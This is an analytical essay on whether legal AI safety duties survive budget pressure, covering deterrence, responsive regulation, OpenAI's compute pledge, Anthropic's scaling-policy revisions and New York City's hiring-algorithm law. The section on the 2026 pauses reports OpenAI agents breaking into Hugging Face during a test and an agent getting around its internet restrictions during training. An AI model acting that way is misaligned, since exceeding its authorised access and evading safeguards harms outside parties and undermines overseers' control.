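# Do legal AI safety duties hold under budget pressure, and are they enforced?

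## What makes a safety duty enforceable, and what puts it under pressure

Companies that build the most capable AI models have for several years publicly promised to assess what a model could do in the wrong hands, limit the risks they found and publish how they did this. Lawmakers have since turned some of those promises into legal duties. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, California and New York passed laws on the largest models in 2025, and Illinois had approved one by mid-2026. The California and New York laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both laws apply chiefly to frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

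A legal AI safety duty depends on funding at both the company and the regulator. Safety work takes staff, computing time and sometimes weeks of delay, and checking that a company did the work takes inspectors, lawyers and technical experts. Either budget can shrink after the law passes, and the company may then neglect the duty or the regulator may fail to enforce it.

### Promise, contract, statute

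A voluntary commitment is a public promise that its maker can change and that no outside party can enforce as such. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 are typical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine AI safety regimes, lists 20 leading AI companies as signatories and says the text was probably negotiated with them in the weeks before the summit. Seventeen companies in China, including Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, made a similar pledge in December 2024 to assess models before releasing them, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A company that breaks such a pledge may damage its reputation or lose customers, but no agency can fine it for the broken pledge alone.

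A contractual term binds the parties who signed it. If a hospital group pays for access to a model on condition that the supplier runs an agreed test before every update, the group can withhold payment or sue when the supplier skips the test. A patient usually cannot enforce the term, and the group and the supplier can agree to drop it at any time. Some signed agreements have less force. CSIS reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. Unless such an agreement gives the agency some remedy against a developer that withholds a model, it is about as enforceable as a promise.

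A statutory duty is something a law requires a specified kind of party to do, with a consequence for failing to do it. A developer cannot opt out of one by changing the policy on its website. For example, California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury.

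Legislators also mix the forms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models (models usable for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots) is voluntary. But Zhang and colleagues point out that providers of the riskiest models may use it to show that they comply with binding obligations in the AI Act, and that those who don't sign must show equivalent compliance another way. California requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks, so the law binds the developer to rules it has mostly written itself.

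### Two budgets, and two ways for a duty to wear away

Safety testing costs a developer money, both to pay testers and in revenue lost while a finished model waits and a rival sells its own. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments get businesses to comply, draws on fieldwork in nursing homes that shows what happens to duties when money is tight. One informant told his directors of nursing to sort their tasks under four headings, "Must do. Should do. Could do. Won't do", and to work down the list until the money ran out. Whether a developer carries out a safety duty under budget pressure likewise depends heavily on which heading its managers put the duty under.

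The fieldworkers found that some nursing homes set a minimum standard of care and pursued profit only once they had met it. Others, many of them run by churches and charities, gave the best care they could until they reached a financial limit. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that even these homes need enforcement, because a financial crisis can push them below the acceptable standard, and the regulator must then punish them to defend it.

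Budget pressure also affects the state, though this gets less attention. An enforcer, the body or person with legal power to investigate a breach and seek a penalty or an order, needs staff who can read a technical file and others who can win in court. Their wages usually come from an appropriation, money that a legislature grants each year and can reduce. The US Department of Energy's environmental, health and safety programmes had $61 million in 1981 and $39 million in 1985. After a scandal, particularly over safety in the nuclear weapons industry, they had $90 million in 1989.

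Either kind of pressure can weaken the text of a duty or the practice under it. Delay, amendment, repeal and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) weaken the text, and all leave a public record. CSIS reports that a requirement for outside evaluation was added to California's bill in July 2025 but was gone from the final version, and that New York's bill lost a similar requirement and its whistleblower protections. These provisions were removed before enactment, so no duty in force became weaker. But the companies that opposed them can still push for changes after a bill becomes law, and a December 2025 executive order set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws. Zhang and colleagues note that preempting those laws would generally still take an act of Congress.

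A legal duty weakens in practice when inspections stop, posts stay unfilled or companies comply only superficially, and none of this is visible in the statute's wording. In 1982 federal auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. After a backlash, enforcement rose to 30 percent above the 1977 level by 1984.

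A single indicator is also not enough to show whether enforcement has weakened. The federal workplace safety agency lost many staff under President Reagan, but it imposed 57 penalties above $100,000 in his second term, after none in his first. The number of inspectors would suggest that enforcement weakened, while the number of large fines would suggest that it grew stronger.

### Five questions

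Five questions bring out most of what separates a duty that binds from one that exists on paper:

1. Is the required act definite?
2. Can an enforcer find out about a breach?
3. Does the sanction exceed what the breach saves?
4. Is the enforcer's money secure?
5. Can the bound party change the duty by itself?

An act is definite if two honest people with the same facts would agree on whether it happened. "Report the incident within 15 days" comes close to meeting this test if the law also defines "incident", but "Manage catastrophic risk responsibly" does not.

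Breaches are especially hard to detect in AI because the tests, the results and the debate over release all stay inside the company. Regulators of older industries have relied heavily on insiders. In Ayres and Braithwaite's fieldwork, some mine safety directors took an inspector aside, described a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and showed the inspector the site and the files. Inspectors got this kind of information when they came as friendly persuaders, but little of it when they came as tough law enforcers. Whistleblower protections also help regulators learn from insiders, and CSIS found them in every regime it compared except New York's law and the Seoul commitments. A private right of action, which lets an affected person sue over a breach, adds enforcers whom the state does not have to pay, but they too must first learn that something went wrong.

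An agency funded by a yearly appropriation can lose its inspectors in one budget round. A regulator funded by fees on the companies it oversees is partly protected from this, though how well depends on the law that sets the fee.

Legal forms differ in who must agree to a change. A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment alone, needs the other party's consent to change a contract, and needs a legislature to change a statute. A statute that requires a company to follow its own rules is harder to classify. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a version of this called enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state steps in when a firm fails to enforce them. Ratification matters because without it, a firm short of money can weaken its rules and still comply with the statute.

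### Ceremonial policies

A ceremonial policy is a rule or document that does not change what the organisation does. The idea goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977), which argues that organisations adopt many of their offices, programmes and procedures because law, the professions and public opinion treat them as proper. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they work.

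When the adopted structure interferes with daily work, the organisation would lose legitimacy if it scrapped the structure and efficiency if it obeyed it fully. It therefore keeps the structure but loosens its connection to the work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. In their account, managers delegate the work to professionals and stop checking it, state goals vaguely, neglect to carry out programmes, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ritual. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore cure rates.

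An AI developer could publish a safety framework and appoint a committee while its sales team sets the release date. Budget pressure adds to the temptation, because outsiders see the framework but not the testing, so a company that needs to save money can cut the tests and keep the framework.

Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies tend to take credentials and stated goals at face value because, as Meyer and Rowan explain, doing so is more stable and certain than inspecting what lies behind them. An understaffed enforcer has good reason to read safety frameworks rather than check whether developers follow them.

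A gap between document and practice does not prove bad faith. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent" and that committed staff often make things work behind the scenes, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall. But the gap does mean that the document proves very little, so evidence of compliance has to come from test records, staffing or a release that somebody actually held back.

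The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how organisations respond to law. Her 1992 article, as described in the Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Organizations and Law*, argues that laws on the relations between employers and employees tend to be ambiguous. The US Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining discrimination, so organisations had to work out what it meant and how to measure compliance. Many created what Edelman calls symbolic structures, such as an equal-opportunity office or a written grievance procedure, which show attention to the law but don't necessarily change how employees are treated.

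*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) describes how judges come to accept a compliance structure as evidence that the employer obeyed the law, which it calls "legal deference to symbolic compliance". The regulated organisations have then helped to define the law that governs them. A vague AI safety statute would give developers the same opportunity, which seems a good reason to word it precisely.

### When a penalty changes the decision

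How large must a penalty be to matter? The usual starting point is an essay that the economist Gary Becker first published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treats an offender as someone making an ordinary choice: a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With p for the probability of conviction, f for the punishment, Y for the income from the offence and U for the utility of a given income, the expected utility is

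EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

For a firm that weighs only money and is indifferent to risk, utility is simply money, and the right-hand side shrinks to Y − p × f. Write S for what the firm saves by breaching its duty, F for the penalty and L for the other losses it expects from a breach, such as departing customers or exclusion from a market. The firm complies when

S < p × F + L

An invented example gives a sense of scale. A developer has revenue of $40 billion a year, or about $1.54 billion a fortnight. Completing a required test would delay a release by two weeks and cost the developer 5 percent of that fortnight's revenue, about $77 million. For now, the example assumes no other losses.

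| Penalty | Probability above which compliance is cheaper |
|---|---|
| $1 million | none: a certain fine still leaves the firm $76 million ahead |
| $77 million | only near certainty |
| $600 million | about 13% |
| $1.2 billion | about 6.4% |

A $1 million fine, the cap per violation in California's law, would not deter the invented firm even if the fine were certain. The $600 million fine is 3 percent of a $20 billion turnover, modeled on the EU's turnover-based fine. It uses the previous year's turnover, and the firm's revenue has since doubled, so a fine based on current revenue would be $1.2 billion and twice the deterrent. Other expected losses add to the deterrent. If the firm also expects a breach to cost it $20 million in business, the $600 million fine deters it once the probability of being fined reaches about 9.5 percent.

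Enforcement can fall short of even a 13 percent threshold, because the enforcer has to discover the breach, prove it and then obtain the full penalty. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the combined probability is 12.5 percent, which is just too low to deter the firm from breaching.

The state's budget affects the developer's calculation because, in Becker's model, the more a government spends on police, court staff and equipment, the easier it is to discover offences and convict offenders. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) summarises the argument that, because fighting crime costs money, a sensible government tolerates an optimal amount of it. If offenders are indifferent to risk, a government can halve the probability of conviction, double the punishment and deter exactly as much crime for less money. At the limit, the cheapest policy is to detect hardly any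 offences and impose an enormous penalty.

Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the sentence. In his model, this means that offenders like risk. The supporting estimates come from felonies such as robbery and burglary and may not apply to a board of directors.

The condition leaves out several things that could change the answer. One is liability, because people harmed by a model may sue for far more than any civil penalty if they can prove what caused the harm. Another is uncertainty about how a court would count violations. If a law sets a penalty of $1 million per violation, the fine is $1 million if the court treats the skipped test as one violation and $14 million if it counts each day of the fortnight. Both are far less than the saving, which it would take 77 violations to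 cancel, even if each were certain to bring the full penalty. Counting each affected user would produce a ruinous fine. Until a court decides what counts as one violation, neither the firm nor the enforcer knows the value of F.

Reputation is harder to handle, because companies seem to value it beyond its effect on sales. Ayres and Braithwaite describe interviews with executives of large corporations that had faced publicity crises over alleged wrongdoing. Few of these companies had suffered economic damage, but the executives still cared deeply.

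Managers also have their own motives for complying. In places where the authorities never prosecuted, for-profit nursing homes quite often agreed to costly improvements, giving researchers reasons such as "because it is the law". The researchers acknowledge that their fieldwork can't show how common this was. They also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who had worked in American wartime price control, that 20 percent of firms would comply with any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably comply, but only if the threat to the dishonest 5 percent was credible. This is one official's impression from the 1940s. If it is even roughly right, the deterrence condition directly describes only a small minority of firms, but most of the others will comply only if they see that minority face a credible threat.

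### Escalating sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite propose an enforcement procedure that accounts for these mixed motives. The enforcer begins with persuasion, because starting with punishment would insult managers who meant to comply anyway. If persuasion fails, the enforcer escalates, because the other managers would exploit endless persuasion. It sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty (a sum a company pays without a criminal conviction), then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence or shuts the plant, and finally revokes the licence permanently. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. The enforcer cooperates as long as the firm does, punishes it when it cheats, and forgives it when it reforms.

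The intermediate steps matter because an agency that can only punish a television station by taking it off the air can hardly ever do so. Politicians and the public would accept it only in an extraordinary case, and stations know this. Similarly, some juries will not convict when they think the sentence is excessive. In the deterrence condition, raising F can therefore lower p, which undermines the idea of spending less on detection and threatening an enormous penalty instead. A billion-dollar fine for a late report might well have this weakness.

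Escalation also discourages stalling. A firm can often gain by delaying compliance and bargaining, because it at least postpones the expense and may win concessions. Stalling becomes less attractive if each round of delay brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections. For an AI developer, for whom two weeks may be worth $77 million, the speed of escalation could matter as much as the size of the final sanction.

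Trying persuasion before punishment suits an agency with little money, up to a point. Persuasion costs much less than punishment, and Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a mining inspectorate that preferred to punish would spend more time in court than in mines. But persuasion works because the agency can still punish companies that ignore it. An agency that has lost its litigators can keep sending warning letters, but companies will soon learn that it can't back them up in court.

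The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity among regulators might suggest. A study of 96 Australian agencies found a cluster that never or hardly ever used their enormous powers, such as closing a business or stopping production on an oil rig. This fits the theory, but it would also fit if industry had captured those agencies, and the researchers could not measure from the data which agencies achieved their goals. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the approach, Braithwaite insists on including a third party in the dealings between regulator and firm, arguing that money will otherwise capture and corrupt the regulator. A trade union or a residents' group could play that role in the nursing homes and mines. It is less obvious who could play it inside an AI company, where few outsiders can see the tests and even fewer can judge them.

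## Voluntary safety promises at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2023, OpenAI promised computing power for safety research, and Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Nobody outside the companies could enforce either promise. OpenAI's safety team reportedly never got the computing power, and Anthropic withdrew its promise in February 2026. But later that year, both companies halted some of their training, apparently without a legal order.

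### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, chiefly time on specialised chips.

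The team didn't know how to calculate the 20 percent. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, a Fortune investigation, nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. OpenAI could even have given it 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. The pledge was also limited to computing power "secured to date", meaning what OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, 20 percent of the old capacity would be 2 percent of the new.

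About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20 percent, however the pledge was interpreted. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

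Most of this evidence is anonymous, though Leike's complaint was on the record. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. The sources all agreed on the shortfall but disagreed about when it began. Five said it got worse after the board briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while another said the team had lacked compute from the start.

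That summer five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, asked the company to describe the steps it was taking or else give the percentage it was dedicating to safety. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the pledge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman then posted that the 20 percent was for safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

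The original announcement partly supports Altman's reading, because OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI reserved the compute for controlling superintelligent systems and described its safety work on current products such as ChatGPT as additional. On Altman's reading, a better content filter for ChatGPT could count towards the 20 percent. The four years also run until July 2027, so OpenAI can still say it has time to deliver. No contract or statute lets outsiders inspect the company's compute records, which would settle the matter.

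This looks much like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, since the pledge stayed in place while the quarterly budget did not follow it. OpenAI also closed other safety teams. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that she left at the end of 2024 after it disbanded two of them, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*. Closing a team makes its work harder for outsiders to trace, though it doesn't prove that the work stopped.

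### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consists largely of if-then commitments. If a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic must put stricter safeguards in place. The company grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic wrote in the original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

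However, the promise had an escape clause, which Anthropic later widened, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, in October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, but it would then have to argue for regulation to the US government. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional.

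Anthropic also changed smaller rules after it had trouble meeting them. It admits in its log of revisions that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer cover sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision. Both changes may have been sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them, but it needed nobody else's consent to make them.

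By Anthropic's own account, the policy did lead to real safety work. Anthropic (2026) reports that it built increasingly accurate filters against chemical and biological weapons to meet the ASL-3 standard, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the policy's first version. It adds that the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards to its operations was "reasonable", but that the cost of safeguards at the next levels might not be.

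### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause and separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections as its own commitment, but its earlier commitment to secure more capable models against theft by states became an industry recommendation. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards that it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts from a lower level and goes higher if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

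In return, Anthropic promised to publish more. It issues a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated public goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months that explains why it went ahead with its models. An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) covers commitments related to competitors, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic will try to match a rival's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. Anthropic had to get outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, so it mostly evaluates its own work.

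Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the trials ended. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible, as the research organisation RAND had judged its highest security level "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported.

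Williams and Freund also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a financial reason to decide that a model had not reached a threshold. Anthropic made that decision itself, and reaching a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any rule that lets a company decide whether its own safeguards are triggered has this weakness, even if a statute requires the company to write the rule.

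Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely saw it this way, and that some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments could be relied on. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for this. One reader commented on his piece that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

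Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause under its old promise, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also acknowledge that breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators, and that a report admitting high risk will draw much less. In terms of the deterrence condition, Anthropic removed a reputational penalty it had imposed on itself. Williams and Freund suggest it could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would have protected the work from budget cuts more directly than a roadmap does.

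Anthropic has kept revising the policy, reaching *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July. Some changes strengthened it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers.

### How the safety frameworks score

Many other companies have policies like Anthropic's. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most risk management in the industry is still voluntary. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks to find out what each one commits its company to do.

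The researchers, at the non-profit SaferAI, took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (for example, with safeguards) and governance (who decides and who checks). A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it.

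| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating | Analysing | Identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
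| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The median score among the twelve companies is 18 percent. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since older industries had decades to develop their practices. But they calculated that a company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent. Much of the gap therefore isn't due to missing knowledge. The clearest example is governance, where the median is 20 percent and copying the best provisions would yield 75 percent. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit, a check that costs money and can embarrass managers.

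Several companies also measure their risk against that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards together. Anthropic's footnote worked similarly.

The study graded documents, so a company's score may not reflect how careful it is in practice. The scores also involve judgement. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, looked at a wider range of evidence and gave Meta only 5 percent. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the policy's top score doesn't apply to version 3.0.

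They did find that some companies had clearly broken their promises. Six companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its test results, although it had committed in its framework to share them.

### The pauses of 2026

Events in summer 2026 suggest that voluntary safety commitments can affect what a company does. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

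OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

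In September an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company took a more expensive step a few days later, dropping the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

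The companies may have stopped out of conviction. Anthropic paused even though its policy no longer implied it had to. It had added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Withdrawing the promise therefore did not remove its willingness to act. But ordinary commercial caution would produce the same behaviour, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

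Fear of an AI-specific fine is a weak explanation for the pauses, since California's cap of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model. Older laws may matter more, because a company whose software breaks into someone else's computers can be sued even if no AI statute exists. The companies therefore had a legal reason to pause, although nobody had ordered them to.

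Political attention was also growing. In May, Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) relayed a report that the White House was considering a working group to vet new models before their release, which gave developers a reason to show they could restrain themselves. On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of Congress, wrote to OpenAI about the July incidents. His letter came too late to explain the pause of 7 August, but eight days before OpenAI announced the training pause. Casar asked for the incident logs and did not get them. In a second letter, published by Representative Casar's office (2026) on 2 September, he called the company's answer insufficient.

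The public record doesn't separate these motives. OpenAI's pauses followed specific incidents that had embarrassed the company or exposed a fault in its controls. Its compute pledge instead required spending on a distant danger in every quarterly budget, and no single refusal of chips would have made news. Voluntary restraint may work better in an emergency than as a standing expense, although a few months at two companies is weak evidence. OpenAI also kept the right to decide when to resume, and said it would do so once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

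### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let outside experts work inside their companies as embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

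Embedded evaluators could be the third party that Braithwaite wanted between regulator and firm, because they would see tests that outsiders can't. But they will find it hard to report a skipped test if the company pays them, chooses what they see and can remove them. Their independence would depend on terms that a public pledge doesn't settle, though a contract could guarantee their access, funding and right to publish. The pledges were less than four weeks old in early October, too recent to have been tested by a tight budget or a disputed release.

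On 29 September President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). These provisions address some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. But the accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). A consumer-protection agency could perhaps punish a company for falsely claiming to have an auditor, but not for lacking one.

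Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). Unless Congress gives that office legal powers over the accord, Clayton can ask a company for its audit but can't fine it for refusing.

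## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: a duty few employers visibly met

Unlike the White House accord, New York City's Local Law 144 carries fines. The city has enforced it since July 2023 against employers and employment agencies that use software to score or rank job applicants. The law does not bind the software's developers, and it aims to expose discrimination rather than prevent catastrophes. But it is an early AI law, and both academic researchers and state auditors have measured how well it works. The agency enforcing it got no extra money, so the results show what can happen to a statutory duty without added funding.

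### What an employer has to do

An employer must first decide whether the law covers its software. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, narrowed that phrase in a 2023 rule. Under the rule, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

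Suppose an employer gives a software score 50 percent of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 30 percent and the CV 20 percent. The law covers the software. If the employer changed the weights to 40, 40 and 20, an applicant would probably notice no difference, but the law would no longer cover the software unless its score could overrule the interviewers.

If the law does cover the tool, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to build or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of these, and then calculates

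impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from the rule, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44 percent). White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is their rate divided by the white rate, or 0.84. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

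Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool and leave it there for six months after the last use.

The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer can give this notice on its website, in the job advertisement, or by post or email. The notice must include instructions for requesting a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

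The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues add that the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations by tool, applicant or job posting, an uncertainty that also surrounds larger AI fines. The department takes complaints from the public, and the city's lawyers can seek a court order. Applicants keep any right they already had to sue, but Wright and colleagues say the law gives them no new one.

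### What 155 students could find

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the audits and notices in October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The students searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages.

The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511. Most had recently hired Cornell graduates, and the researchers had added 100 leading internship providers and employers from a pilot study. The sample therefore leans towards professional jobs and is weak evidence about employers such as warehouses. The pilot was a search for published audits, so including its employers probably raised the number of audits found in the main study.

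Only 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Just 11 employers had posted both in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document:

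- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but is keeping it private to limit legal risk.
- It sends notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where people can't easily find them.

An employer can comply by using no tool or by sending its notices by email. Outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer that breaks the law by using a covered tool while it looks for an auditor. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They could count the employers that visibly complied, but they couldn't calculate a rate of breach because they didn't know how many employers the law covered.

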